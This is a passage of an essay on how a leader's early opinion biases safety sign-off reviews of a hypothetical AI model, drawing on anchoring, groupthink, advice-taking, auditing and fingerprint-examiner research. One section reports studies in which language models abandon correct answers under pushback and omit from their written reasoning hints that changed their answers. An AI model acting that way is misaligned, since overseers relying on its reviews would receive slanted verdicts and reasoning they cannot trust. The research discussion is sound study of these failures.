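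Paying people to be accurate has also done little to reduce anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman's payments failed, as did a prize that Wilson and colleagues offered for the best estimate. Incentives had small or null effects in the metastudy, although *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found somewhat weaker anchoring in studies that used them. A reviewer who wants to be accurate still has to know how far the anchor has moved her judgment, and the lawyers who called the dice irrelevant evidently didn't know how far the dice had moved theirs.

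Studies appear to conflict on whether expertise weakens anchoring. In the German studies, experienced judges were influenced about as much as people with little experience, and felt much more certain of their answers. But Rachlinski and colleagues cite other experiments in which knowledge did weaken anchoring, as it did in the metastudy. Both findings could hold if knowing the answer to a question weakens anchoring but general professional experience does not. A judge with long experience may still have no firm idea of the right sentence for a particular crime. When Englich and colleagues gave judges identical files on one shoplifter, their decisions ranged from acquittal to 15 months in prison. An AI safety expert who has reviewed ten models could be equally unsure about Heron.

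Most sign-off reviews already require written reasons, but these may not prevent anchoring, because a person can usually find reasons for an answer she has already reached. Rachlinski and colleagues note that explaining a choice has reduced anchoring in some research, but it did not help when they asked administrative law judges to explain their awards.

Asking people for reasons against the anchor, which psychologists call "consider the opposite", is more promising. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this on car experts. They suggested a high or low price for a used car and asked the experts to value it, but first asked some of them for arguments against the suggested price. Those experts' valuations depended less on the price they had heard. The metastudy and *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also found that interventions designed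 to counter anchoring reduced it on average.

Mussweiler and colleagues derived the technique from the theory of selective accessibility, but the metastudy's results fit insufficient adjustment better. The technique may therefore work for reasons other than the one they proposed.

For Heron, the technique would require a reviewer who had heard the chief executive's remark to write down the best reasons why the model was not fine before giving her verdict. The unfinished safeguard tests would probably have been prominent on her list. If the chief executive had instead called Heron worrying, she would have had to list reasons for thinking it safe. The technique takes almost no effort, but the reviewer has to recognise that she has heard an anchor. It also reduces the anchor's effect without restoring the opinion she would have formed alone.

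### Language models as reviewers

Text supplied with a question can influence a language model's answer, even though the model has no career to protect. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, added hints to questions for OpenAI models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and found that the answers shifted with the hints. Supplying hints from several angles, so that no single one dominated, helped reduce the effect. Telling the model to ignore the hint, having it reason step by step or having it reflect on its answer was not enough.

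Models also defer to opinions, which researchers call sycophancy. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then gave them rebuttals. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, with similar rates for GPT-4o (57%) and Gemini (62%). In 44% of cases they changed a wrong answer to a right one, and in 15% they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Rebuttals that included citations were the most likely to make a model abandon a correct answer.

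So most of the deference in that experiment was useful. But the researchers supplied a correct rebuttal whenever the model's first answer was wrong, and no chief executive is right every time a reviewer is wrong. Models gave way somewhat more often when the rebuttal came without their own earlier answer in the conversation (62% of cases) than when it came after that answer (57%).

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang et al., 2025) found that newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are still swayed by claims about what other people think. Models including DeepSeek-R1 judged which of several answers was best, alongside added claims that most people preferred one answer or that an authority supported it. The reasoning models resisted these claims better than ordinary models on questions of fact but remained susceptible. Special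 instructions reduced the biases by up to 19% on matters of preference and 14% on matters of fact, while asking the models to reflect on their own judgements reduced them by up to 10% and 16%. These were the largest reductions, so typical ones would have been smaller.

A model's written reasoning may not reveal the influence either. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor had indicated a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, averaged over several types of hint. An auditor who read such reasoning in Heron's file would often find a plausible argument about the test results and no mention of the chief executive.

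This matters when a company lets a model draft or check a safety assessment. Anthropic has already included a review by Claude in a Risk Report, the assessment of its models' catastrophic risks that it publishes periodically. If someone pastes the notes of Wednesday's product meeting into the model's instructions along with the test results, the model also reads the remark that Heron "looks fine". The draft may then favour release, and a human reviewer who never heard the remark will start from that draft. Running ten copies of the model would not help, because all ten would read the same notes.

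One advantage of language models over people is that a company can start again with a fresh copy. It can give one copy only the evidence, a second the evidence and a leader's score of 3, and a third the evidence and a leader's score of 9. With enough repetitions, the company could calculate the model's anchoring index for that assessment from the second and third sets of answers, and use the first set as the uninfluenced verdict. Developers have since replaced all the models in these experiments with stronger ones, so a company would do better to run such a test than to rely on the percentages above.

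### From a number to a safety verdict

In most of the human experiments, participants spent a few minutes estimating a number that nobody would use. A reviewer of an AI model may spend days on the evidence, discuss it with colleagues and know that a mistake could hurt people. She may also answer yes or no rather than give a number.

A few results come from more serious subjects. Plous, as he recounts in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, surveyed more than 2,000 people between 1985 and 1987 about the likelihood of nuclear war, a subject he chose because most of them had already thought and cared about it. Mussweiler and colleagues include estimates of that likelihood among the judgements that anchors have shifted. There is also some evidence from real courts, where sentences have consequences and judges have every reason to take them seriously. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a study in which Maryland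 judges received wrong sentencing recommendations because someone had mishandled the forms, and their sentences reflected the errors.

But Rachlinski and colleagues also cite Diamond and colleagues (2011), who analyzed video recordings of real juries and concluded that fears about the influence of lawyers' demands for damages were overstated. Real jurors discussed the demands and seemed less receptive to them than participants in mock trials had been. Safety reviewers can also argue with one another before they decide, but the jurors, unlike the reviewers, did not work for the person whose view might sway them. Auditors and fingerprint examiners are a closer comparison than experiment participants guessing the height of Mount Everest, because reaching verdicts is part of their daily work.

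## Experiments in which a leader or group states a preference first

In most anchoring experiments, one person judges alone after seeing a number. A few older experiments are closer to Heron's case because a leader tells a group his or her preference before the group decides. Most of these tested groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's theory that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives. Janis thought leaders made this worse by announcing their preferences early, and advised them to stay impartial at first.

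### Leaders who press their own solution

Flowers (1977) gave teams of undergraduates a personnel crisis at a school to resolve. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) reports that Flowers trained some leaders to press for their own decision and for unanimity, and others to lead more openly. Teams with open leaders suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the team members were friends or strangers made no difference, although Janis had thought closeness essential.

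*Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser's (1998) review of groupthink research, describes an experiment in which Leana (1985) gave groups of students a hypothetical business problem. Some leaders stated their preferred solution early, while others encouraged everyone to take part. Groups whose leaders had stated a preference proposed and discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's. But their members privately agreed with that solution less than members of the other groups agreed with theirs.

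Flowers found that groups with pushy leaders proposed fewer solutions and mentioned fewer facts, whereas Leana found that the leader's style affected only the solutions. If Leana's result applied to Heron, reviewers who had heard that the model "looks fine" would still mention the unfinished safeguard tests, but might not think to propose a delay or a restricted release. If Flowers's result applied, they might not mention the tests either.

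Later work mostly supports Flowers's findings. In *Testing the groupthink model*, groups whose leaders promoted their own solutions discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Esser also cites an experiment by Fodor and Smith in which groups shared less information and considered fewer proposals when their leaders had a strong need for power. Moorhead and Montanari found that leaders who promoted a solution discouraged dissent, as expected, but that their groups considered more alternatives, contrary to the other findings.

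Aldag and Fuller complained that these experiments used only students, who had no continuing power relationships or office politics to worry about. Kyle's 1980 thesis, *Groupthink in decision making*, is an exception. Kyle recruited 192 staff of government bodies and companies, put them in groups of four and asked them for policies on immigration and capital punishment. The results did not support groupthink theory as a whole, but the leader's style influenced the quality of the discussion more than anything else did.

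The leader's behaviour is the part of groupthink theory that has held up best. Aldag and Fuller thought that even this finding was partly true by definition, since a group whose leader does not allow it to explore alternatives will explore few. The experiments also combined several kinds of leader behaviour, such as stating a view, arguing for it and demanding unanimity. Heron's chief executive did much less, making one remark before moving on to pricing.

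Peterson (1997), in *A Directive Leadership Style in Group Decision Making*, separated two of these behaviours, advocating a solution and controlling how the group reaches its decision. In both elite and experimental groups, control of the process strongly predicted how well the group worked and how good its results were. Advocacy had much weaker and less consistent effects, and Peterson concluded that the usual advice exaggerates its dangers. A chief executive who says "looks fine, but nobody signs until the safeguard tests are complete" might therefore do less harm than one who states no view but gives reviewers only one afternoon.

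Peterson's finding is the best argument in this literature against worrying about preliminary views. But it concerns groups that make a decision together, and such a group can decide well by following a sensible leader. A sign-off review is supposed to produce a second opinion, and that independent opinion can be lost even when the decision is good. The evidence on leaders is also limited. *Participative or directive leadership behaviors for decision making in crisis management teams* (Uitdewilligen, 2022) found surprisingly little research comparing the benefits of the two styles.

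### Hidden profiles

Groups can also overlook evidence without a leader's influence. A hidden profile is a decision in which the best option becomes apparent only if people pool facts that each of them alone knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, explain the idea with seven arguments for one option and four for another. Suppose Heron had three reviewers, and there were seven equally good reasons to delay it (D1 to D7) and four to release it (R1 to R4).

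| Who | Reasons to release | Reasons to delay | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | R1, R2, R3, R4 | D1, D2, D3 | Release |
| Second reviewer | R1, R2, R3, R4 | D1, D4, D5 | Release |
| Third reviewer | R1, R2, R3, R4 | D1, D6, D7 | Release |
| All three, if they pool what they know | 4 reasons | 7 reasons | Delay |

A thorough discussion would solve the problem, but Stasser and Titus expected most discussions to fall short. People tend to recall and argue for whatever supports the option they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows is more likely to come up than a fact that only one person knows. If each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to all three has about a 66% chance of being mentioned, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one.

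Stasser and Titus tested this by asking students in groups of four to choose a student president. The best candidate had eight good points and each rival had four. When every member read all the information about the candidates, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate after discussion, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. In other groups, each member read only two of the best candidate's eight good points, though together the four members had all eight. Those groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred before they talked.

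Many researchers have since repeated the result with other tasks. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 such studies, in which groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) found the same difficulty in language models. In *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, they divided the facts among several copies of a model and let them confer. With GPT-4.1 and five other models, the groups did worse than a single copy that had all the facts.

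### Forming a preference too early

Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, showed that having all the facts is often not enough for a group to succeed. Their participants read misleading partial information about some job candidates, then read the record of a discussion that contained all of the information. Although no leader or colleague had pressed them to favor their first choice, most still failed to identify the best candidate because they rated facts that supported that choice as better than facts that contradicted it.

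In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (2010), Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues measured how much an early choice affects the final one. They wrote three lists of facts about candidates for a professorship. Each list alone favoured the wrong candidate, but the three together favoured the right one. Of the participants who read one list, named a favourite and then read the other two, only 25% ended up choosing the right candidate. Of those who received all three lists at once and made no early choice, 78% did. These percentages come from just 16 and 18 people respectively, but the gap is too big to be plausibly due to chance.

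*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* offers a rival explanation. It attributes the failures to repetition, because people do not take into account that they have seen the same argument several times. However, repetition alone seems to have done little harm in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment. Their three lists repeated some facts, but people who read the lists together did almost as well as a group who read every fact once, 87% of whom were right.

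So a sign-off reviewer's own early view can bias her too. If Heron's reviewers had recorded a verdict on Monday, when they had the test results but not the written assessment, they might have spent the rest of the week defending that verdict.

### Learning what others prefer

Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, tested how learning other group members' preferences affects people's decisions. In their first three experiments, participants received partial information about several candidates. Some were also told the other members' preferences, which the researchers had made up. Everyone then received the information that the other members supposedly held. Participants who were told these preferences were less likely to find the best candidate, even when one of the other members supposedly favoured that candidate.

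The researchers found that people who had heard the preferences paid less attention to the facts that followed, and they traced the effect to this. Jarrett (2010), in *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*, reports that these people also did worse on a memory test. The first two experiments ruled out two other explanations, that people were bolstering their own positions or that they had too much to read. A fourth experiment, in which 180 students met face to face in groups of three, gave the same result.

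This is probably the most worrying finding for Heron. If the chief executive's remark made a reviewer skim the section on safeguard tests, her second opinion would be poor even if a decision-maker knew exactly how much weight she gave the chief executive's view and corrected for it.

The experiments are biased against early preferences because researchers design hidden profiles so that people's first impressions are wrong. Where first impressions are usually right, sharing them might save time and do little harm. The preferences also came from equals rather than a boss. A boss's preference might attract more deference, but it might also make a conscientious reviewer read more closely, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

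Initial disagreement seems to improve group decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, studied 135 groups of three and found that groups whose members began with different preferences made better decisions than groups whose members all began with the same wrong one. Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Effects of consensus information and task demonstrability on preference-consistent information evaluation*, found that people who knew they were in the majority were more biased towards their own preference when they judged facts that only one member had known. A reviewer who leans towards release and then hears that the chief executive does too may likewise become less receptive to a colleague's evidence against it.

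### Leaders who do most of the talking

Even without stating a preference, a leader can use up most of the time a group has for pooling facts. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) studied leaders who had been made to feel powerful. These leaders talked more, and their teams communicated less openly and performed worse. The Institute for Public Relations' *Power, Leadership Communication, and Organizational Culture* summarises one of the three studies, in which 106 students in 20 teams took part in a simulated expedition up Mount Everest.

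The damage appeared only when the talkative person was formally the leader. Tost and colleagues attribute this to team members letting an official leader take over the discussion, but not a colleague who merely acts like one. Anchors, by contrast, seem to work even when they come from someone without authority. A product manager's opinion might therefore anchor Heron's reviewers as much as the chief executive's, but the chief executive is much more likely to keep them from speaking.

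The Association for Psychological Science's *Beware the Long-Winded Leader* reports a simple remedy. Leaders became more open to other people's input, and their teams did better, when the researchers told them that everyone in the group had something unique to contribute. A similar reminder would help in a joint meeting, but reviewers would still know what the chief executive had already said.

### How far people follow advice

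Experiments on advice give a more direct measure of w, the weight on the leader's view. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), participants estimated the dates of historical events, saw another person's estimates and then gave final answers. Since the researchers had each person's answer from before and after the advice, they could calculate a weight for every judgement:

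w = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

This weight describes each person separately, unlike an anchoring index. Participants typically gave the advice a weight of roughly 0.3. Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people discounted it partly because they know the reasons behind their own opinions but not the reasons behind an adviser's. Advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

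Suppose Heron's reviewer had recorded a risk score of 6 and then learned that the chief executive's was 3. With a weight of 0.3, she would revise her score to 5.1, just enough to keep Heron blocked. With the index from the wheel of fortune experiment, Heron would have passed. The difference is too small to mean much by itself, since the tasks were so unlike each other. But people who take advice in these experiments have already committed to an answer, while Heron's reviewers had written nothing when they heard the remark, so they could well have given it more weight.

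Researchers who study advice usually complain that people give it too little weight. When the adviser is as accurate as the person advised and their errors are independent, someone who moves only 30% of the way toward the advice, instead of halfway, is ignoring useful information. This is a strong argument against permanently withholding the chief executive's view from reviewers. A chief executive may know that a similar safeguard failed at another company, or may have seen a dozen launches when the reviewer has seen two. A reviewer who follows advice based on such knowledge will tend to be right more often.

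She will also be less useful as a second opinion, for the reason given in the double-counting model. An exchange in the International Cognition and Culture Institute's webinar *Decision-making for a social world* makes a similar point. If you consult your closest friend knowing that the friend will agree with you, the agreement is poor evidence that you are right. Heron's chief executive was in that position on Friday, because both approvals came from people who had already heard the preferred answer.

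In Yaniv and Kleinberger's procedure, participants write an answer, hear the advice and then write a second answer. This preserves their first opinion while letting them use the adviser's information. If Heron's reviewers had worked in this order, the chief executive could have influenced their final scores as much as was sensible, and the score of 6 would still have been on file.

### Estimates that converge

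Group members can also all influence one another. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime, and paid them for accuracy. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, some saw the other group members' estimates or the average of them, and others saw neither. Those who saw this information gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate.

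Farrell disputed the gloomy reading of these results in a published reply, *Social Influence Benefits the Wisdom of Individuals in the Crowd* (2011). Farrell reanalysed the data and found that the individual students' estimates had become more accurate after they saw the others'. Both sides can be right, because of a simple identity:

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average + variance of their estimates.

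Suppose Heron's true risk is 7 and three reviewers give it 3, 6 and 9. Their average is 6, so its squared error is 1. The variance of the scores is 6, so the individuals' average squared error is 1 + 6 = 7. The reviewers then see one another's scores, and each moves halfway to the average, which gives 4.5, 6 and 7.5. The individuals' average squared error falls to 2.5, so a typical reviewer has become much more accurate. But the group's average is still 6, and its squared error is still 1.

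The board, however, now sees scores between 4.5 and 7.5 instead of between 3 and 9. It might reasonably conclude that the experts largely agree, even though they have learned nothing new about Heron. The file no longer contains the 9, which might have prompted someone to ask what that reviewer had noticed.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, let people revise their estimates after seeing those of their neighbours in an online network. When everyone had equal influence, the group's average became more accurate. When everyone saw the estimate of one central person, the group moved towards that estimate and often became less accurate. An AI company whose staff all hear from the chief executive is much more like the second network, so Lorenz and colleagues' warning applies more to a dominant leader than to a conversation among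 equals.

### Public agreement and private belief

People who appear to agree with a leader may not believe what they say. The best-known evidence comes from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which a student said which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but several actors posing as students first gave the same wrong answer aloud. On those trials the real students gave the wrong answer about a third of the time, though people judging alone hardly ever did. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The Power of Social Influence*, repeated the experiment and found an error rate of 33%. The rate was still 25% when they paid people for correct answers.

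Many of Asch's students later said that they had seen the right answer but had not wanted to stand out. This is called compliance, which means agreeing publicly without believing privately. Students made far fewer errors in a version where they wrote their answers down while the actors spoke aloud. Leana's groups seem to have complied too, since they accepted their leader's solution while privately agreeing with it less. Esser describes McCauley's reanalysis of six government decisions that looked like groupthink. McCauley found compliance in two, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam. In the other four, the advisers seem to have believed what they agreed to.

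A sealed written verdict that the chief executive never reads should prevent most compliance with the chief executive's view, even if the reviewer writes it after hearing that view. But it cannot undo a change in what the reviewer thinks. The participants in Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's first three experiments chose individually, with no boss to please, and still made worse decisions after learning others' preferences.

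To avoid privately changing her mind, a reviewer has to write down her verdict before she hears the leader's view. Deutsch and Gerard (1955) tested this with Asch's line-judgment task in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Participants who wrote down their answers before learning the others' answers made far fewer errors than those who didn't, even if nobody else would see what they had written. Commitment also makes people stick to wrong answers, as Faulmüller and colleagues' early choosers did, so the reviewer should read all the evidence before writing her verdict. For Heron, that would have meant finishing the written assessment and filing both verdicts before Wednesday's product meeting, or not showing the chief executive the chart until both were filed.

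## Studies of professional reviewers who know a superior's or colleague's verdict

Junior auditors collect evidence on a company's accounts and draw conclusions from it, and a manager or partner in their firm then reviews the work. The junior often knows what that superior thinks, because the two work closely together. Subordinates also get better performance ratings when their work matches the superior's opinion, according to evidence cited in *The Effect of Review Mode and Reviewer Preference on Auditors' Performance* (Duh, Lin and Liao, 2016). Heron's reviewers were in much the same position, except that they were checking someone else's assessment.

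### Hearing the partner before or after the evidence

The experiment closest to Heron's case is in Wilks (2002), *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*. Auditors have to judge whether a client is a "going concern", meaning that it can stay in business for the near future, and the evidence is often mixed. Wilks gave auditors such a case and told some of them the partner's view before they evaluated the evidence and others afterwards. Accounting firms were then starting to review work while it was still under way, so subordinates were hearing partners' views earlier.

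Both groups knew the partner's view by the time they gave their verdict, so both had the same reason to please the partner and the same chance to learn from an expert. If those were the only influences, the two groups should have agreed with the partner equally often. But the auditors who heard the view first gave verdicts closer to it and rated individual pieces of evidence as more favourable to the partner's side. Psychologists use the term "predecisional distortion" for people bending their reading of the evidence towards a conclusion before they have officially reached one.

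The ratings alone would not prove distortion, since an auditor eager to please could have slanted those too. The verdicts are more convincing, but auditors who had already weighed the evidence may have stuck to their first impression out of stubbornness, which would also have widened the gap. This hardly matters to a company choosing when its chief executive should speak, because the order changes the verdict either way.

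Suppose again, with invented numbers, that Heron's reviewer would score the risk at 6 on her own and that the chief executive's score is 3. If she hears the chief executive's view after studying the evidence, she moves to 5.4 out of deference. If she hears it beforehand, she ends up at 4.8. Wilks's comparison would detect the 0.6-point difference between 5.4 and 4.8, but it would miss the 0.6-point drop from 6 to 5.4 because both groups defer.

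In a second experiment, Wilks tested whether auditors anticipate this. They expected subordinates to side with their superiors, but did not expect hearing the superior's view earlier to strengthen that tendency. A chief executive who also overlooks the effect of timing might allow for some politeness in reviewers' approvals but still correct too little.

Professionals can distort information even without a superior's influence. *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* found that both groups substantially distorted new information to favour whichever option they tentatively preferred, though auditors did so less than salespeople. Making people answer for their decisions, as a supervisor's review would, reduced the distortion somewhat among salespeople but not among auditors. A superior's early view may therefore do harm by giving reviewers a tentative preference,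 which then biases how they read new evidence.

### Whose view distorts the evidence

Kim's *The impact of hierarchical distance on the level of predecisional distortion* followed up Wilks's work by studying auditors in the Australian and South Korean offices of one large international firm. The auditors distorted evidence only towards a superior's view. This is hard to reconcile with the student experiments on hidden profiles, in which the preferences of equals made people neglect the facts, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

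Kim expected more distortion in South Korea, where the culture puts more emphasis on rank, but found less. Interviews suggested the South Korean auditors had a lower opinion of their superiors' expertise. In a second study, distortion disappeared when auditors had reason to think the superior lacked expertise, and was greatest when the superior was clearly an expert. Kim and Harding (2017) developed this research in a journal article, *The effect of a superior's perceived expertise on the predecisional distortion*.

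On this evidence, a chief executive who used to be a leading AI researcher would distort Heron's review more than one who came up through sales. Kim was fairly relaxed about this distortion and thought it might even make audits more efficient. When auditors knew nothing about the superior's expertise, distortion was greatest if the superior's view called for a more cautious audit, which is reassuring if the main worry is missed fraud. But a reviewer can trust an expert without misreading the evidence. She can read the test results as they stand and then give the expert's opinion some weight. If she also reads each result in the light of that opinion, she counts it twice, even before anyone else averages her view with the expert's.

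The share of this influence that is deliberate may depend on the firm. *Conscious and Subconscious Influences of a Superior's Known Preferences* compared 125 senior auditors from large and small firms. Both groups leaned towards their superior's preference, but auditors in small firms did so more. In large firms most of the influence came from unconscious distortion, while in small firms it came mainly from auditors managing the impression they made on their superior. The researchers had predicted a difference because large and small firms control their staff's work differently. It is hard to say which kind of firm an AI company resembles, because it may employ thousands of people but have only a handful of safety reviewers, all of whom know the chief executive.

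One early study found that a partner's preference had no significant effect. Gramling (1995), in *The influence of client and partner preferences on audit judgments*, asked audit managers at one firm how far they would rely on work by a client's own internal auditors. Pressure from the client over fees did make them rely on it more. The study is a weaker test of the influence of a preliminary view than Wilks's, because the participants were managers rather than juniors and the partner favoured a general approach to auditing rather than a conclusion about this client.

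Gramling also noticed that fee pressure changed how much auditors relied on the internal auditors but not how good they thought the internal auditors were. She guessed that other people's preferences affect what auditors accept as good enough. A safety reviewer who has heard that the model "looks fine" might likewise describe Heron's half-finished safeguard tests accurately but decide that they are sufficient.

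### The evidence auditors look for

Other experiments varied a superior's general attitude to the client instead of the superior's verdict. In *The influence of auditors' justification processes on their decisions* (Peecher, 1996), auditors assessed clients' explanations for an odd jump in income. Some auditors worked for a superior who wanted them to make use of the client's insights, and others worked for one who wanted objectivity or scepticism. According to *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments* (Duh, Chang and Chen, 2007), the first group found the explanation more plausible, but only when the client had a reputation for integrity.

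Turner (2001), in *Accountability Demands and the Auditor's Evidence Search Strategy*, studied an earlier stage of the work, the search for evidence. The auditors in her study had to assess whether a client would collect the money its customers owed. Those whose superior worried about auditors spending time on evidence against the client's explanations examined fewer items than those with a sceptical superior, and tended to choose items that the client's explanation pointed to. Turner also found that auditors examined fewer items, and spent less time on each, when they had to choose an action than when they had to state a belief. Safety reviewers may therefore search less thoroughly if their form requires only an approval decision than if it requires an estimate of the risk.

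In a 2007 experiment, Duh and colleagues measured the effect Peecher found, using auditors in Taiwan who averaged less than two years' experience. The auditors first estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that a client's explanation accounted for a sharp rise in its profit margin. They then learned their manager's attitude, worked through the case and estimated the likelihood again. The average estimate rose from 62.5 to 70.0 among auditors with a trusting manager and fell from 73.1 to 64.6 among those with a sceptical one.

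This result is less certain than it looks. The final averages of 70.0 and 64.6 did not differ significantly, so the result depends on how each group's average changed. The group that happened to start low went up and the group that started high went down, a pattern that chance alone tends to produce. An analysis that adjusted for the different starting points still found an effect, but it compared only 12 people with 13.

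In the same study, other auditors judged a more structured matter. Two of 32 purchase orders showed prices that did not match the invoices, and the client blamed a price rise by the supplier. The manager's attitude made no detectable difference here, and confidence in the explanation fell by 7 to 9 points in every group. Clear guidelines leave less room for a favoured answer. The company's limit on help with a dangerous laboratory procedure gives reviewers a similarly clear standard for judging Heron. They have no such standard for deciding whether half of the planned attempts to break its safeguards are enough, so a leader's preliminary view could influence that judgement more.

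In a 2016 experiment by Duh and colleagues, 78 auditors with about four years' experience read the same file on a maker of games consoles whose unpaid customer bills had changed sharply. They rated how well the company's explanation accounted for the change, from 1 to 10, and listed the evidence they had considered. Some expected to defend their work to the manager in person, others by email.

| Average per auditor | Manager trusts the client | Manager's attitude unknown | Manager doubts the client |
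|---|---|---|---|
| In person: rating of the explanation | 6.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| In person: supporting items listed | 2.85 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| In person: opposing items listed | 0.08 | 1.92 | 2.46 |
| By email: rating of the explanation | 6.4 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| By email: supporting items listed | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| By email: opposing items listed | 0.39 | 1.50 | 0.92 |

The 13 auditors who were going to meet a trusting manager listed one opposing item between them, while the 13 who were going to meet a sceptical manager listed 32. Anyone who later read only the trusting group's papers would have concluded that the file contained almost nothing against the client. The two groups' written reasons differed far more than their ratings, which were only about one point apart.

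When auditors expected an email rather than a meeting, the gap in the evidence they listed was narrower, but the gap in their ratings was not. Part of the narrowing came from auditors writing less. Those with a sceptical manager listed 3.3 items in total when they expected a meeting and 1.6 when they expected an email. Auditors may also have noticed things they chose not to list.

In both experiments, the trusting manager also reminded auditors to finish on time and to be ready to justify any excessive hours. Some of the effect may therefore come from pressure to limit hours rather than from knowing the manager's opinion. A chief executive who is keen to launch will often convey both an opinion and time pressure, but the experiments don't show how much effect "looks fine" would have on its own.

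When auditors did not know their manager's attitude, they behaved much as if the manager were a sceptic. Turner found the same. So if a chief executive kept quiet about Heron, the reviewers would probably prepare for hard questions.

A leader can also state a preference about how reviewers work rather than what they conclude. In *Mitigating the Effects of Auditors' First Impressions of Client Personnel*, Holderness (2022) argues that a supervisor known to value effectiveness over efficiency can protect auditors from being swayed by how much they like a client's staff.

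### Outsiders and biased colleagues

In *The Effects of Supervisor Preferences and Group Engagement Oversight*, Lauck (2015) asked whether a second audit team could offset a supervisor's optimism. When a large group of companies is audited, one team audits a subsidiary and another is responsible for the audit of the whole group. Subsidiary auditors with an optimistic supervisor planned more hours and proposed to check more unpaid bills with the customers who owed them when the group team took an active part than when it only read the finished work. With a sceptical supervisor, the group team's involvement made no difference. For Heron, this suggests that an outside evaluator would do more good by working alongside the reviewers than by reading their approvals on Friday.

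Telling reviewers that a colleague is biased may not help. In an experiment described by Salisbury (2015), experienced auditors checked a colleague's recommendation on how far to write down the value of an asset. Those who learned how pleasant the colleague had found the client wanted an even smaller write-down than the colleague had recommended. Those who learned that the client was extremely unpleasant wanted a much larger one. Yet Accounting Today's *Audit Reviews Don't Make Up for Personal Biases* reports that 38 of 40 seasoned auditors in a supplementary experiment saw at least some chance that such feelings would distort a colleague's judgement. The researchers' explanation is that trying to ignore a fact keeps it in mind. If so, "the team that wrote this assessment loves Heron, so discount it" would be a poor instruction to give a reviewer.

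### The Brandon Mayfield case

Fingerprint examiners compare a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known person, and a second examiner then verifies the conclusion. In 2004 this check failed at the FBI. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people that March, Spanish police sent the FBI an image of a fingerprint found on a bag of detonators. A computer search produced 20 candidates, and an FBI examiner wrongly matched the print to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner and the head of the unit confirmed the match, knowing their colleague had already made it.

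In April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its examiners and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May an examiner appointed by the court also declared a match, and on the same day the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield went free the next day. The court's examiner was independent of the FBI, but he knew what it had concluded.

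*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (US Justice Department, Office of the Inspector General, 2006) examines how the error occurred. Mayfield's print happened to be unusually similar to Daoud's. After finding real similarities, the examiners began to see features in the unclear Madrid print because they had seen them in Mayfield's. They relied on tiny details that the image could not support and explained away a whole region that did not match. When the Spanish police disagreed, the FBI did not properly re-examine the print.

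The Inspector General did not accept the FBI's initial explanation that the quality of the digital image had caused the error. Mayfield's religion did not explain the original match either, because the examiners did not yet know that he was a Muslim or that he had represented a man convicted in a terrorism case. The Inspector General thought that learning this probably made them slower to reconsider the match. One examiner conceded that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the match had been to someone without that background.

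An international panel convened by the FBI put more weight on the people involved. The first examiner was a respected supervisor, and the panel thought colleagues were not expected to disagree with him. Heron's case is close to this, with the large difference that its chief executive had looked at a chart, while the supervisor had studied the print.

Nobody knows whether blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion, would have prevented Mayfield's misidentification. The two prints were so alike that a blind examiner might have made the same mistake. But the case does show that even three confirmations can add little assurance when everyone giving them already knows the first examiner's conclusion.

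### Experiments on fingerprint examiners

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that a colleague described as the FBI's mistaken Mayfield match. Each pair actually came from the examiner's own casework, and the examiner had declared it a match about five years earlier. Although the examiners were told to ignore the context, three now said that the prints did not match, one said that there was too little information to decide, and only one stood by the match.

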